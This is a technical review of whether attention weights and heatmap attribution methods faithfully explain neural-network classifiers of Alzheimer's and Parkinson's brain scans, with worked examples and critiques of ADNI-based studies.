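The best-known argument about attention began with recurrent networks. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied LSTMs that read text in both directions and have a single attention layer on top. The tasks included judging film reviews and finding diagnoses in hospital discharge notes. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

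Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. The average rank correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the classification tasks. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, it was 0.65 to 0.81. They suspect that the recurrent layers cause the difference, because each word's hidden state can contain information from every other word. The same should be true of a transformer after its first layer.

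Next they shuffled the weights at random and often found little change in the prediction, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. Finally, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01, and they often found them. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the prediction stayed the same. The main exception was notes that the model classed as showing diabetes, where a few words were decisive and changing the weights changed the output.

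Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to how they searched for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false, and they proposed four tests.

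The first test replaced the learned weights with equal ones. This made almost no difference on two news tasks, so those tasks were of little use for studying attention. On the diabetes task, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The second test retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary with the starting point alone. The weights were stable for short film reviews but varied considerably for notes on patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes less surprising.

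In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this model too. The fourth test trained a complete adversarial network to match the original model's predictions while using different attention weights. It succeeded on all four remaining datasets with little or no loss of accuracy, although its weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave adversarial weights to the simpler model, whose F1 scores are shown in the table.

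| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly contain information about which words matter, and on three of the four tasks the adversary's weights contain much less. But the adversary also shows that a network can make nearly the same predictions with quite different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that this should make anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" hesitate, though weights may still offer a plausible one. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) cites Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that faithfulness,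 unlike plausibility, can be evaluated without human judgement. An attribution has to be faithful, and neither side of the dispute showed that attention weights are.

Later tests have given mixed results. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes experiments in which Serrano and Smith altered attention weights and found that the largest ones often did not mark the parts of the input that mattered most. *CVTA* (2026) reports a better result for a model that forecasts irregular time series, which resemble patients' visits more than film reviews do. It set the weights of the three most attended variables to zero, rescaled the rest and measured the change in error, then did the same for the three least attended variables. The forecasts consistently got worse without the top three, and the paper concludes that the weights are faithful.

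The test is good evidence that the variables with the largest weights matter to this model on average. It doesn't show whether a variable with a weight of 0.4 contributes twice as much as one with 0.2, or whether either one raises or lowers the forecast. It also measured the forecast's error, not how much the forecast changed, and a variable can change a forecast a lot without making it more accurate.

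### Attention in Alzheimer's models

*AT-Attn* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies attention across visits to data from 1,520 ADNI participants. The model receives MRI scans, six cognitive scores per visit and seven fixed characteristics such as education and APOE4. It classifies the diagnosis at the last visit from a record that includes that visit, so it identifies the current stage of disease rather than forecasting a later one.

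The scans supply the queries and the cognitive scores supply the keys and values. A weight is therefore the share of one visit's cognitive scores that the model mixes into its representation of a scan, possibly from another visit. A penalty reduces the weight of distant visits:

score = q · k / √d − exp(gap in years / τ)

Each head learns its own τ. If τ were three years, cognitive scores from three years away would get about 18 per cent as much weight as equally well-matched scores from the same visit.

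Shorter gaps often received more attention, but the largest weight fell on the nearest visit only about a quarter of the time, and on visits beyond the second-nearest nearly half the time. Du and colleagues conclude that the model treats closeness in time as a soft preference. That is a fair description of the weights, but the distant visits may have had values that added little. In addition, 544 of the final classifier's 800 inputs come from the scans, the cognitive scores and the fixed characteristics without passing through this attention layer.

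Du and colleagues also present three patients whom the full model classified correctly but a version without MRI misclassified. For each patient, they list the two scans with the highest weights.

| Correct diagnosis | Diagnosis without MRI | Visits with a scan | Highest-weighted scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | MCI | 3 of 6 | Year 2 (0.638), year 4 (0.326) |
| MCI | Normal | 3 of 4 | Baseline (0.501), year 3 (0.250) |
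| Dementia | MCI | 3 of 3 | Year 1 (0.514), baseline (0.321) |

Du and colleagues describe these as the scans that contributed most to the decision, and suggest that earlier scans can provide useful evidence. But they compare a model trained with scans to one trained without any, which can't show which scan corrected the diagnosis. One could test this by deleting the year 2 scan from the first patient's record, running the model again, and then doing the same with each of the other two scans. They report no such test, although each of these patients had only three scans.

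The other experiments measured average accuracy. Shuffling the visit dates reduced it from 0.719 to 0.666, which is good evidence that the model uses timing. Gradient boosting without any scans also reached 0.719, so the scans may not be necessary for this level of accuracy.

Moghaddami and colleagues retrained their transformer with some inputs removed, rather than presenting its attention weights as explanations. With only the most recent visit, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.874 to 0.816. Removing the cognitive scores reduced it to 0.736, while removing the MRI volumes left it unchanged. Retraining avoids the problems with attention, but a retrained network may use its inputs differently from the original one. The results are also group averages, as in the minimalRNN ablation.

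### Why agreement between methods is not faithfulness

If attention weights are unreliable, other attribution methods are available, but they often disagree with each other. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this disagreement in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*. They converted ADNI records into text and trained a language model to distinguish people with Alzheimer's from controls, which it did with 72 per cent accuracy. They also trained it to separate controls from two stages of MCI. Like AT-Attn, the model diagnoses disease rather than forecasting it.

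Mamalakis and colleagues blame part of the disagreement on the network's internal units, many of which respond to several unrelated things. They therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's output as a combination of many more features, only a few of which are active at once and each of which ideally has a single meaning. They applied six attribution methods to the model's last layer, with and without this step, and took a weighted average of the results. They then trained another transformer, the "explanation optimizer", to produce attributions close to that average.

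They measured sparseness, which is higher when a few inputs receive most of the credit, and two kinds of instability: how much an attribution changes relative to small changes in the model's input, and relative to small changes in its output. The table gives the results for ADNI participants with Alzheimer's.

| Version | Sparseness | Input instability | Output instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer alone | 0.42 | 5.05 | 16.35 |
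| With sparse features | 0.27 | 1.62 | 12.93 |
| With sparse features and a constraint | 0.40 | 5.44 | 16.30 |

The sparse features made the attributions much more stable but spread them over more inputs. The constraint, which encourages a simple linear pattern across patients, restored the sparseness but lost nearly all the gain in stability. The optimizer's training objective includes all three measures, so good scores on them partly result from training for them.

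None of these measures tests faithfulness. An explanation that gave every patient the same numbers would be perfectly stable but wrong for most of them. Averaging can also make an attribution worse. In the linear model from the first section, tau contributed exactly +3 to the patient's forecast. If one method gave +3 and two others gave +1, the average would be about +1.7, which is less accurate than the first method alone. If all three gave +1, they would agree and all be wrong. This can easily happen, because attribution methods often share assumptions, such as the same reference input.

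Mamalakis and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to interpret the highest-ranked parts of the text. With sparse features, the selected text pointed to recognisable signs of cognitive decline. Without them, it emphasised artefacts such as instruction counts and patterns that resembled labels. Mamalakis and colleagues count this in favour of sparse features, but the comparison tests plausibility. If the model being explained did rely on label-like patterns, the attribution that highlighted them was the faithful one, and it revealed a serious fault in that model.

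## How heatmaps are made from convolutional networks

Most of the models described so far use measurements that other software has extracted from a scan, such as the volume of the hippocampus. A convolutional network takes the scan itself, a three-dimensional grid of cells called voxels, each with a brightness value. An attribution gives every voxel a number, and a heatmap displays these numbers over the brain. Two heatmaps of the same patient and the same network can look quite different, because the methods that produce them measure different things.

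### From a scan to a probability

The basic component of a convolutional network is a filter, a small cube of weights. The network places a 3 × 3 × 3 filter over part of the scan, multiplies its 27 weights by the voxels underneath and adds up the results. It repeats this as it moves the filter across the scan, producing a new grid called a feature map, with high values wherever the scan matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge between tissue and fluid. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) sets negative values to zero, and max pooling shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The next layer applies its own filters to all these feature maps together, so later filters respond to more complicated patterns over larger areas.

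Liu, Yadav and colleagues (2019), in *On the design of convolutional neural networks for automatic detection*, built a network that sorts ADNI scans into normal, MCI and Alzheimer's dementia. Its widest version has these stages:

| Stage | Size of each map | Number of maps |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | 96 × 96 × 96 | 1 |
| After block 1 | 47 × 47 × 47 | 32 |
| After block 2 | 21 × 21 × 21 | 256 |
| After block 3 | 8 × 8 × 8 | 512 |
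| After block 4 | 5 × 5 × 5 | 512 |

Block 4 outputs 64,000 numbers. A fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, reduces them to 1,024, and another reduces those to three scores. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. When the network also received the patient's age, it classified 68 per cent of the test scans correctly.

The scan has 884,736 voxels, and the first fully connected layer alone has more than 65 million weights. Size is only part of the reason the network is hard to interpret. A linear model of the same scan would have one weight per voxel, and one could display the weights as an image. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the brain, so none of a filter's weights is specific to the hippocampus. If a network contains only convolutions, ReLUs, max pooling and fully connected layers, its score for any one scan is a weighted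 sum of the voxels plus a constant. But the weights vary from scan to scan because they depend on which values survive the ReLUs and pooling.

### Five ways to make a heatmap

The methods are easiest to compare on a network with three inputs, which stand for three voxels:

A = ReLU(x(1) + 2x(2) − x(3))

B = ReLU(0.5x(1) − x(2) + x(3))

score = 4A + 2B

If the voxels have values of 2, 1 and 3, then A is 1, B is 3 and the score is 10.

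The **plain gradient** method takes the trained network and one scan, and computes how fast the score for a chosen class changes as each voxel changes. It needs only one backward pass. In the example the gradients are 5, 6 and −2, so raising the first voxel by 0.01 would raise the score by 0.05. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) classes this as a measure of sensitivity, unlike methods that divide the output into contributions. As in recurrent networks, the gradient can be close to zero where a unit has saturated, even if the input mattered. Gradient maps of scans are also noisy. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) explains that voxels with similar values can have very different gradients. A variant called guided backpropagation gives cleaner images by discarding negative gradients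 at every ReLU during the backward pass.

**Grad-CAM.** The method introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016) looks for the places where the last convolutional layer found features that favour the chosen class. It averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get one weight per map, w(k). It then adds up the maps, M(k), in those proportions and removes negative values:

heatmap = ReLU(w(1) M(1) + w(2) M(2) + …)

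The heatmap is only as detailed as that layer. In Liu and colleagues' network, the last feature maps measure 6 × 6 × 6 before pooling, so each value would cover a block of 4,096 voxels once the map was stretched over the scan. *PlgFormer* uses an earlier layer, with maps of 36 × 44 × 36, to get a finer heatmap. But Munroe and colleagues note that earlier layers tend to respond to edges in the brain image, so the resulting heatmaps tend to highlight edges too.

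Grad-CAM has also been used on models that separate stable MCI from progressive MCI. In *Alzheimer's disease recognition via long-range state space model using multi-modal brain images*, the average map highlighted the middle cingulate, cuneus, precuneus and occipital cortex. This group average is plausible because earlier studies had linked these regions to progression.

**Integrated gradients.** *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) addresses saturation by adding up gradients along a straight path from a reference input, x′, to the patient's scan, x. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the formula:

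contribution of voxel i = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x(i) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the scan. In practice, software averages the gradients at a series of images blended from the two. The contributions add up to the difference between the two outputs, f(x) − f(x′). For the product of amyloid and tau in the first section, amyloid's contribution is 2 × 3.5 = 7 and tau's is 3 × 2 = 6, the same as when averaging the two orders. In the three-voxel network, with a reference of zero, the contributions are 10, 6 and −6, which add up to the score of 10.

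For images, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a black image as the reference. This is awkward for Alzheimer's disease because fluid fills the space left by lost tissue, and it looks dark on the usual structural MRI scan. Any voxel that is already black gets a contribution of exactly zero, because x(i) − x′(i) is zero, however much the network relies on that voxel. An average healthy brain as the reference would avoid this problem.

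**Occlusion** covers one patch of the scan, runs the network again and records how far the score falls. It then moves the patch and repeats, so every position needs a separate run. Setting each of the three voxels to zero in turn lowers the score by 6, 2 and −6, so without the third voxel the score rises to 16. These changes add up to 2 instead of 10, partly because losing either of the first two voxels is enough to switch A off. If both hippocampi provide the same evidence, covering one may have little effect.

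Munroe and colleagues also warn that a covered patch in a healthy brain may look like disease. Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021) deliberately used this resemblance in *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*. They took a healthy person's scan, which their network gave a 20 per cent probability of disease, and moved a 30 mm cube through it, halving the grey matter values inside the cube to imitate tissue loss. The effect was strongest when the cube just touched an important region, which thinned the region instead of weakening all of it.

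**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).** Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to divide a classifier's decision among pixels. Like the version for transformers, it works backwards from the output and keeps the total relevance constant. It can start from the score for any class. *Hybrid multimodal late fusion frameworks for bvFTD classification in imbalanced dementia datasets*, for example, makes separate maps for Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia and healthy brains.

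LRP has several rules for dividing the relevance. The positive-weight rule, which Dyrba and colleagues used in their convolutional layers, is

R(j) = Σₖ [a(j) w⁺(j, k) / Σᵢ a(i) w⁺(i, k)] × R(k)

R(k) is the relevance of unit k in the later layer, a(j) is the activation of unit j in the earlier layer, and w⁺(j, k) is the weight between them, with negative weights replaced by zero. The rule therefore divides each later unit's relevance among the earlier units that increased its activation, in proportion to how much each one increased it.

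In the example, A contributes 4 points to the score and B contributes 6, so their relevances are 4 and 6. The first two voxels each add 2 to A, so each gets 2 of A's points. The first voxel adds 1 to B and the third adds 3, so the first gets 1.5 of B's 6 points and the third gets 4.5.

| Voxel | Value | Relevance from A | Relevance from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
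| 3 | 3 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The third voxel gets the most relevance, although removing it would raise the score by 6. The rule counts the increase in the score from raising B but not the larger decrease from lowering A. The next table compares the methods except Grad-CAM, which scores locations in a deep layer rather than individual inputs.

| Method | Question | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
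| Gradient | How fast does the score change with a slight change in this voxel? | 5 | 6 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the difference from the reference belongs to this voxel? | 10 | 6 | −6 |
| Occlusion | How far does the score fall without this voxel? | 6 | 2 | −6 |
| LRP, positive weights | How much of the evidence for this class came through this voxel? | 3.5 | 2 | 4.5 |

A bright area on a positive-weight LRP map therefore may not have raised the score overall. One reason to use the rule anyway is that subtracting the opposing evidence can hide a small damaged structure if the tissue around it looks healthy, as Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) point out in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*.

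### What the maps show in Alzheimer's disease

Böhle and colleagues compared LRP with guided backpropagation on a network that distinguishes Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing. They used 969 ADNI scans from 344 people, and the network classified 88 per cent of the test scans correctly. Both methods highlighted areas such as the hippocampus and amygdala. Guided backpropagation gave similar maps for patients and controls, whereas LRP assigned much more relevance to patients' scans than to those of controls. Böhle and colleagues take this as a sign that LRP shows the evidence for the disease in a particular person.

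Part of that contrast comes from how LRP works. The relevance in an LRP map adds up to the network's score for Alzheimer's, which is higher for people whom the network classifies as having it. Patients would have more relevance in total even if LRP put it in the wrong places.

The location of the relevance is more informative. Among correctly classified patients, those with smaller hippocampi had more LRP relevance there (correlation −0.56). The correlation for guided backpropagation was 0.10, which was not statistically significant. The LRP maps also varied between individuals. The network gave two patients a probability of disease above 90 per cent, but one had most relevance in the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus, and the other had much of it in frontal areas. Böhle and colleagues suggest that this difference might reflect subtypes of the disease, but they had no independent evidence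 of either patient's subtype. They also caution that a heatmap cannot show whether the network responded to shrinkage or to shape, or whether one region mattered only in combination with another.

Dyrba and colleagues found a stronger relationship with hippocampal volume. They trained a network on 663 ADNI scans to separate healthy people from those with MCI or dementia, and tested it on 1,655 people from three other samples. In the German sample, the correlation between hippocampal volume and relevance in the hippocampus was −0.87. Relevance across the whole brain also correlated with hippocampal volume, at −0.62, as one would expect if people with smaller hippocampi get higher disease scores. The stronger correlation for relevance in the hippocampus suggests that the maps also highlight a sensible region.

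The network was hardly more accurate than hippocampal volume alone:

| Test sample | Dementia or healthy: network | Dementia or healthy: volume | MCI or healthy: network | MCI or healthy: volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI-3 | 0.913 | 0.917 | 0.684 | 0.683 |
| Australia (AIBL) | 0.950 | 0.927 | 0.763 | 0.741 |
| Germany (DELCODE) | 0.953 | 0.943 | 0.775 | 0.774 |

All the figures are AUCs. They fit the idea that the network mostly learned to measure hippocampal shrinkage, although two measures can be equally accurate for different reasons.

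Dyrba and colleagues also trained ten versions of the network, each on about 600 of the same 663 scans. The correlation between hippocampal relevance and volume ranged from −0.88 to −0.44, even though the versions were about equally good at recognising dementia. A patient's heatmap can thus depend noticeably on which of several similar networks produced it. Each map may still be faithful to its network, since the networks may have learned different rules, but a single map is a poor guide to the disease itself.

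### Using heatmaps to forecast dementia

These networks recognise disease that is already present. *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia* (Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues, 2024) also used heatmaps to forecast who would progress from MCI to dementia.

The heatmaps came from a dementia classifier trained on scans from 854 people with dementia and 854 controls matched for age, sex and scanning site. The classifier's AUC was 0.908. A mixture of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) rules that emphasised positive evidence produced the heatmaps, and any remaining negative relevance was then removed.

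Leonardsen and colleagues checked the maps by comparing their average with a meta-analysis of 394 earlier experiments on where the brain changes in dementia. The correlation was 0.64, but maps from a network with random weights reached 0.40, so a good part of this agreement did not depend on learning anything about dementia. In a second check, which gave a clearer result, they replaced the most relevant parts of each scan with noise, one cube at a time for 20 steps. The predicted probability of dementia fell by an average of 0.231 over the steps, compared with less than 0.01 when they chose the cubes using maps from the random network or from a network that recognises sex. They acknowledge that this test is partly circular, because it measures the output of the same model that produced the maps.

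The regions with the most relevance were the nucleus accumbens, the amygdala and the parahippocampal gyrus. Surprisingly, the hippocampus was not among them. Leonardsen and colleagues think the network detects shrinkage from the gaps around a structure, and that its filters cover areas larger than the structure. LRP would then place the relevance beside the hippocampus instead of on it. If they are right, a doctor who reads the map as a picture of the damaged tissue will be slightly wrong about where the damage is.

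The forecasts covered 1,138 ADNI participants with MCI whose scans were not used to train the classifier. During follow-up, 304 progressed to dementia, 754 stayed stable and 80 improved. The classifier already separated these groups well. Its average dementia probability was 0.13 for those who improved, 0.33 for those who stayed stable and, even counting only scans taken before the diagnosis, 0.65 for those who progressed.

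A heatmap with more than five million voxels is too large to use directly with so few people. Leonardsen and colleagues therefore reduced each map to 64 numbers by principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation between maps. The first component measured how much relevance there was overall. Others captured differences between left and right or between front and back, and most of the rest described finer local patterns. They then trained three models to forecast, from a single visit, whether a person would have dementia one to five years later. The results at five years were:

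| Inputs to the forecast | AUC | Balanced accuracy | Converters identified | Non-converters identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 0.515 | 51% | 9% | 93% |
| Age, sex and dementia probability | 0.889 | 83.6% | 83% | 84% |
| Age, sex, dementia probability and heatmap | 0.903 | 84.1% | 82% | 86% |

Adding the classifier's single probability raised the AUC by 0.374, and adding the heatmap raised it by another 0.014. The second gain was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but balanced accuracy rose by half a percentage point, and the model with the heatmap identified slightly fewer converters. Leonardsen and colleagues describe the evidence that the maps add information as modest. Their inputs did not include memory tests or hippocampal volume, so the comparison does not show whether heatmaps would improve on an ordinary clinical assessment.

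The small gain is also weak evidence of faithfulness. A heatmap contains spatial information from the scan that a single probability leaves out, and this could help a forecast even if the map misrepresented how the classifier worked. Using the classifier's internal features as inputs might have helped just as much.

The maps explain why a scan looked like dementia at the time, but not the forecast of what would happen later. A separate model made that forecast by combining the 64 components with the probability, age and sex. To explain it, one would need to work out how much each component contributed and then trace that contribution back to the brain. Each forecast used only one visit, so there were no contributions from different visits to compare. Leonardsen and colleagues do propose showing doctors a series of maps, one per visit, as a record of how the disease develops.

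When the classifier missed a person with dementia, the heatmap looked just like a healthy person's, which limits the use of heatmaps for catching errors.

### Dopamine scans in Parkinson's disease

Nazari, Kluge and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI to improve acceptance of convolutional neural networks for automatic classification*, applied LRP to scans of the dopamine transporter, a protein that becomes scarcer in the striatum as Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine-producing cells. Their 1,296 scans came from people with uncertain symptoms. They trained their network to reproduce two experienced readers' judgements of whether the signal was normal or reduced, not to forecast progression. It agreed with the readers on 95.8 per cent of 288 test scans.

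In every scan with a reduced signal, the most relevant region was the putamen, part of the striatum, on the more affected side of the brain. The readers would look there too. The disease has a compact, well-known signature on these scans, so a plausible map is much easier to obtain than in Alzheimer's disease.

The errors differed from those in Leonardsen and colleagues' study. The network missed ten scans with a reduced signal, and in seven of them the heatmap resembled those of correctly identified cases. When Nazari and colleagues classified the scans by the average relevance in the putamen instead of the network's output, accuracy rose to 96.9 per cent, a gain of three scans. They suggest that inconsistent maps might help to identify mistakes. But it is hard to accept a map as an explanation of the network's answer if it fits the correct diagnosis better than that answer does.

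## Do heatmaps show what the network used?

A heatmap that highlights the hippocampus is plausible in Alzheimer's disease, but it is faithful only if the network relied on the hippocampus for that patient. The map alone is not enough to tell whether it did. A method that tends to highlight the hippocampus would hide a network's reliance on something else, such as the edge of the skull. If a map highlights the skull, either the network or the method could be at fault.

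In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate age from MRI scans, then compared its heatmaps for people with multiple sclerosis and healthy people. LRP put more relevance on the ventricles in patients than in healthy people, while SmoothGrad, which averages the plain gradient over many slightly noisy copies of a scan, put less. Each map could be correct by its own method's definition of relevance, but anyone who takes a brighter ventricle to mean that the network used it more will draw opposite conclusions from them.

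### Changing the scans and retraining

Before training, many researchers remove the skull, scalp and other non-brain tissue from each scan, a step called skull-stripping. Software estimates where the brain ends and blanks out everything beyond, which leaves a sharp artificial edge. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether networks use that edge.

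They took 990 ADNI scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's dementia and 990 from 201 cognitively normal people of similar age and sex. After aligning the scans to a standard brain, they made eight versions of each, four with the skull and four without. One version in each set of four kept the full range of greys. In the other three, voxels brighter than a threshold became white and the rest black. They trained the same small network on each version up to 30 times, varying the split of the data and the starting weights.

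| Version of the scan | Accuracy with skull | Accuracy after skull-stripping |
|---|---|---|
| Full greyscale | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Skull-stripping raised accuracy on greyscale scans by more than ten percentage points. Removing all the contrast between grey and white matter from the stripped scans lowered accuracy by at most three and a half points. The low threshold is the most revealing because it turns most of the brain solid white and leaves little except the outline. Higher thresholds also show the ventricles and the area around the hippocampus.

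This shows that an outline is enough for an accuracy of 78 per cent, but the network trained on stripped greyscale scans may not have relied on the outline, because it also had the ventricles and hippocampus available. The heatmaps provide some evidence that it did. Tinauer and colleagues found that LRP placed most of the relevance at the edge of the brain. The maps for stripped greyscale scans also resembled those for stripped black-and-white scans (correlations of 0.51 to 0.58) far more than those for greyscale scans with the skull (0.13). They conclude that skull-stripping encourages the network to use a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but is not the disease signal.

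"Shortcut" may be too strong a word, because the brain's outline can reflect real atrophy. As the brain loses tissue, its surface recedes and its grooves widen. Aligning each scan to a standard brain removes only some of these differences. The high-threshold scans with the skull also reached 78.0 per cent, although no software had drawn an edge around the brain, so much of the useful shape was there before stripping. The outline would be a true shortcut if the software cut patients' brains differently for a reason other than atrophy, such as blurring from movement in the scanner. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Repeating it with a different stripping program would help to do so, and would also show whether the network still works in hospitals that use that program.

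### Penalising relevance outside the brain

In an earlier study, the same group tried to prevent the problem during training. *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* (Tinauer, Heber and colleagues, 2022) used scans of 128 people with Alzheimer's and 290 healthy people, all from one scanner. An ordinary network's heatmaps were brightest on the scalp and skull when the group left the skull in the scans, and at the edge of the brain when they removed it.

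Their alternative computes an LRP heatmap for every scan during training and includes it in the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − total relevance inside the brain

Because LRP keeps total relevance fixed, more relevance inside the brain means less outside it. The results below are for scans aligned to a standard brain without warping.

| Model | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
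| Ordinary network, with skull | 74.3% |
| Ordinary network, skull-stripped | 79.5% |
| Relevance-guided network, with skull | 86.2% |
| Logistic regression on three brain volumes | 82.0% |

The guided network's relevance lay in deep tissue beside the ventricles and was much more concentrated. The most relevant tenth of voxels held about 75 per cent of it, compared with 35 per cent for the network trained on skull-stripped scans and 20 per cent for the one trained without guidance on scans that included the skull.

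The gain in accuracy is encouraging but uncertain, because results varied by several points between the five parts of the data and there was no separate test set. The regression used only the volumes of the whole brain, the grey matter and the ventricles, yet it beat both ordinary networks in the table. Tinauer and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary networks mainly measure overall shrinkage.

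The guided network's heatmaps are not independent proof that it ignores the skull, because training rewarded maps with relevance inside the brain. A more direct test would be to alter the skull in new scans and see whether the predictions change.

### Comparing methods and networks

Networks trained on scans that include the skull do not always produce heatmaps that highlight it. Martin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis*, left the skull in, and most of their heatmap methods still put the highest values inside the brain. They trained on single slices instead of whole scans, started from networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, and randomly varied the contrast, size and noise of the images.

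They mainly wanted to know whether explanations agree. They used two network designs: a convolutional network (ResNet) and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them much as other transformers process visits. For each design, they trained separate networks on slices seen from the front (coronal), from the side (sagittal) and from above (axial). They applied eleven attribution methods, nine of which worked on both designs. They argue that a region becomes more credible when different methods and networks all highlight it.

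To compare the two designs, they averaged each method's maps over everyone whom the network classified as having Alzheimer's and kept the top 10 per cent of pixels. They measured the overlap with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × number of shared pixels ÷ (pixels in map 1 + pixels in map 2)

Identical maps score 1, and two random selections of a tenth of the pixels score about 0.1. On coronal slices, which show the hippocampi well, the best scores were 0.67 for LIME and 0.64 for the plain gradient. Grad-CAM maps generally overlapped little. On sagittal slices, the maps hardly overlapped, whichever method was used.

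Low overlap does not prove that a method is wrong. Many brain regions shrink together in dementia, so the two networks may have relied on different ones. The sagittal networks were also less accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 66 to 69 per cent, compared with 75 to 79 per cent for the coronal networks. High overlap is not proof that a method is right either, because a program that traced the edges in a scan, without using either network, would produce the same map for both and score a perfect 1.

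Martin and colleagues also tested whether the maps help forecast conversion from MCI to dementia three to four years later. They averaged the values in each person's map and gave that average to a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The other inputs were age, sex, education, APOE4 status and MMSE score, and in some versions the image network's predicted probability of dementia. The test group had 56 people, of whom 31 converted.

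| Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|
| Clinical information | 0.603 |
| Clinical information and average saliency | 0.644 |
| Clinical information and predicted probability | 0.785 |
| All three | 0.795 |

The probability raised the AUC by 0.182, and adding saliency raised it by another 0.010. That second gain may be overstated, because the rows with saliency show the best of many combinations of method and network. It is similar to the 0.014 that Leonardsen and colleagues gained from much more detailed maps. An average over the whole brain contains no information about location, so this result cannot show whether the maps highlighted the right places.

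*An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* (Singh, Brima and colleagues, 2025) judged explanations by whether they separate people with different diagnoses. A clustering algorithm grouped people by the LRP relevance in each brain region, without seeing their diagnoses. The relevance came from a network that distinguishes healthy people from those with Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match between groups and diagnoses, clustering scored 0.39 with relevance, 0.32 with regional volumes and cortical thickness, and 0.43 with all of these together.

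This approach saves experts the work of marking the correct regions. But the network was trained on the diagnoses, and Singh and colleagues kept only measurements that were statistically related to diagnosis. Relevance could therefore separate the groups well even if LRP had assigned it to the wrong regions. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not capture the network's whole decision process.

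### Comparing maps with a known answer

One way to check a heatmap is to compare it with the changes seen in a patient's later scan. In *ICAM-reg*, Bass, da Silva and colleagues (2021) used scans from 61 ADNI participants taken before and after they converted from MCI to Alzheimer's dementia. They aligned each person's two scans and subtracted one from the other to map what had changed in the brain.

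ICAM-reg is a generative network, not a method for explaining an existing classifier. It redraws a scan as if it belonged to the other diagnostic group, and the heatmap is the difference between the redrawn scan and the original. The network also estimates the person's MMSE score. The table shows how closely each method's maps matched the real changes, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Match with the real change |
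|---|---|
| ICAM, an earlier version without MMSE | 0.683 |
| ICAM-reg | 0.655 |
| VA-GAN, an older generative method | 0.653 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.541 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 |
| Occlusion | 0.360 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.321 |

These scores measure how well a map shows the effects of the disease, not how well it shows what the network used. A classifier needs only enough evidence to tell the groups apart. If it used the hippocampus alone, a faithful map would leave out shrinkage elsewhere and get a low score. The last four methods in the table explained a classifier, so their scores are weak evidence of how faithful they are.

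A map that matches the disease well may still not contain the changes that matter to a classifier. In a separate experiment, Bass and colleagues used ICAM and VA-GAN to make older people's scans look younger, then gave the altered scans to an independent classifier. It classified 82 per cent of ICAM's scans as young but only 12 per cent of VA-GAN's, although the two methods had scored similarly on the dementia scans.

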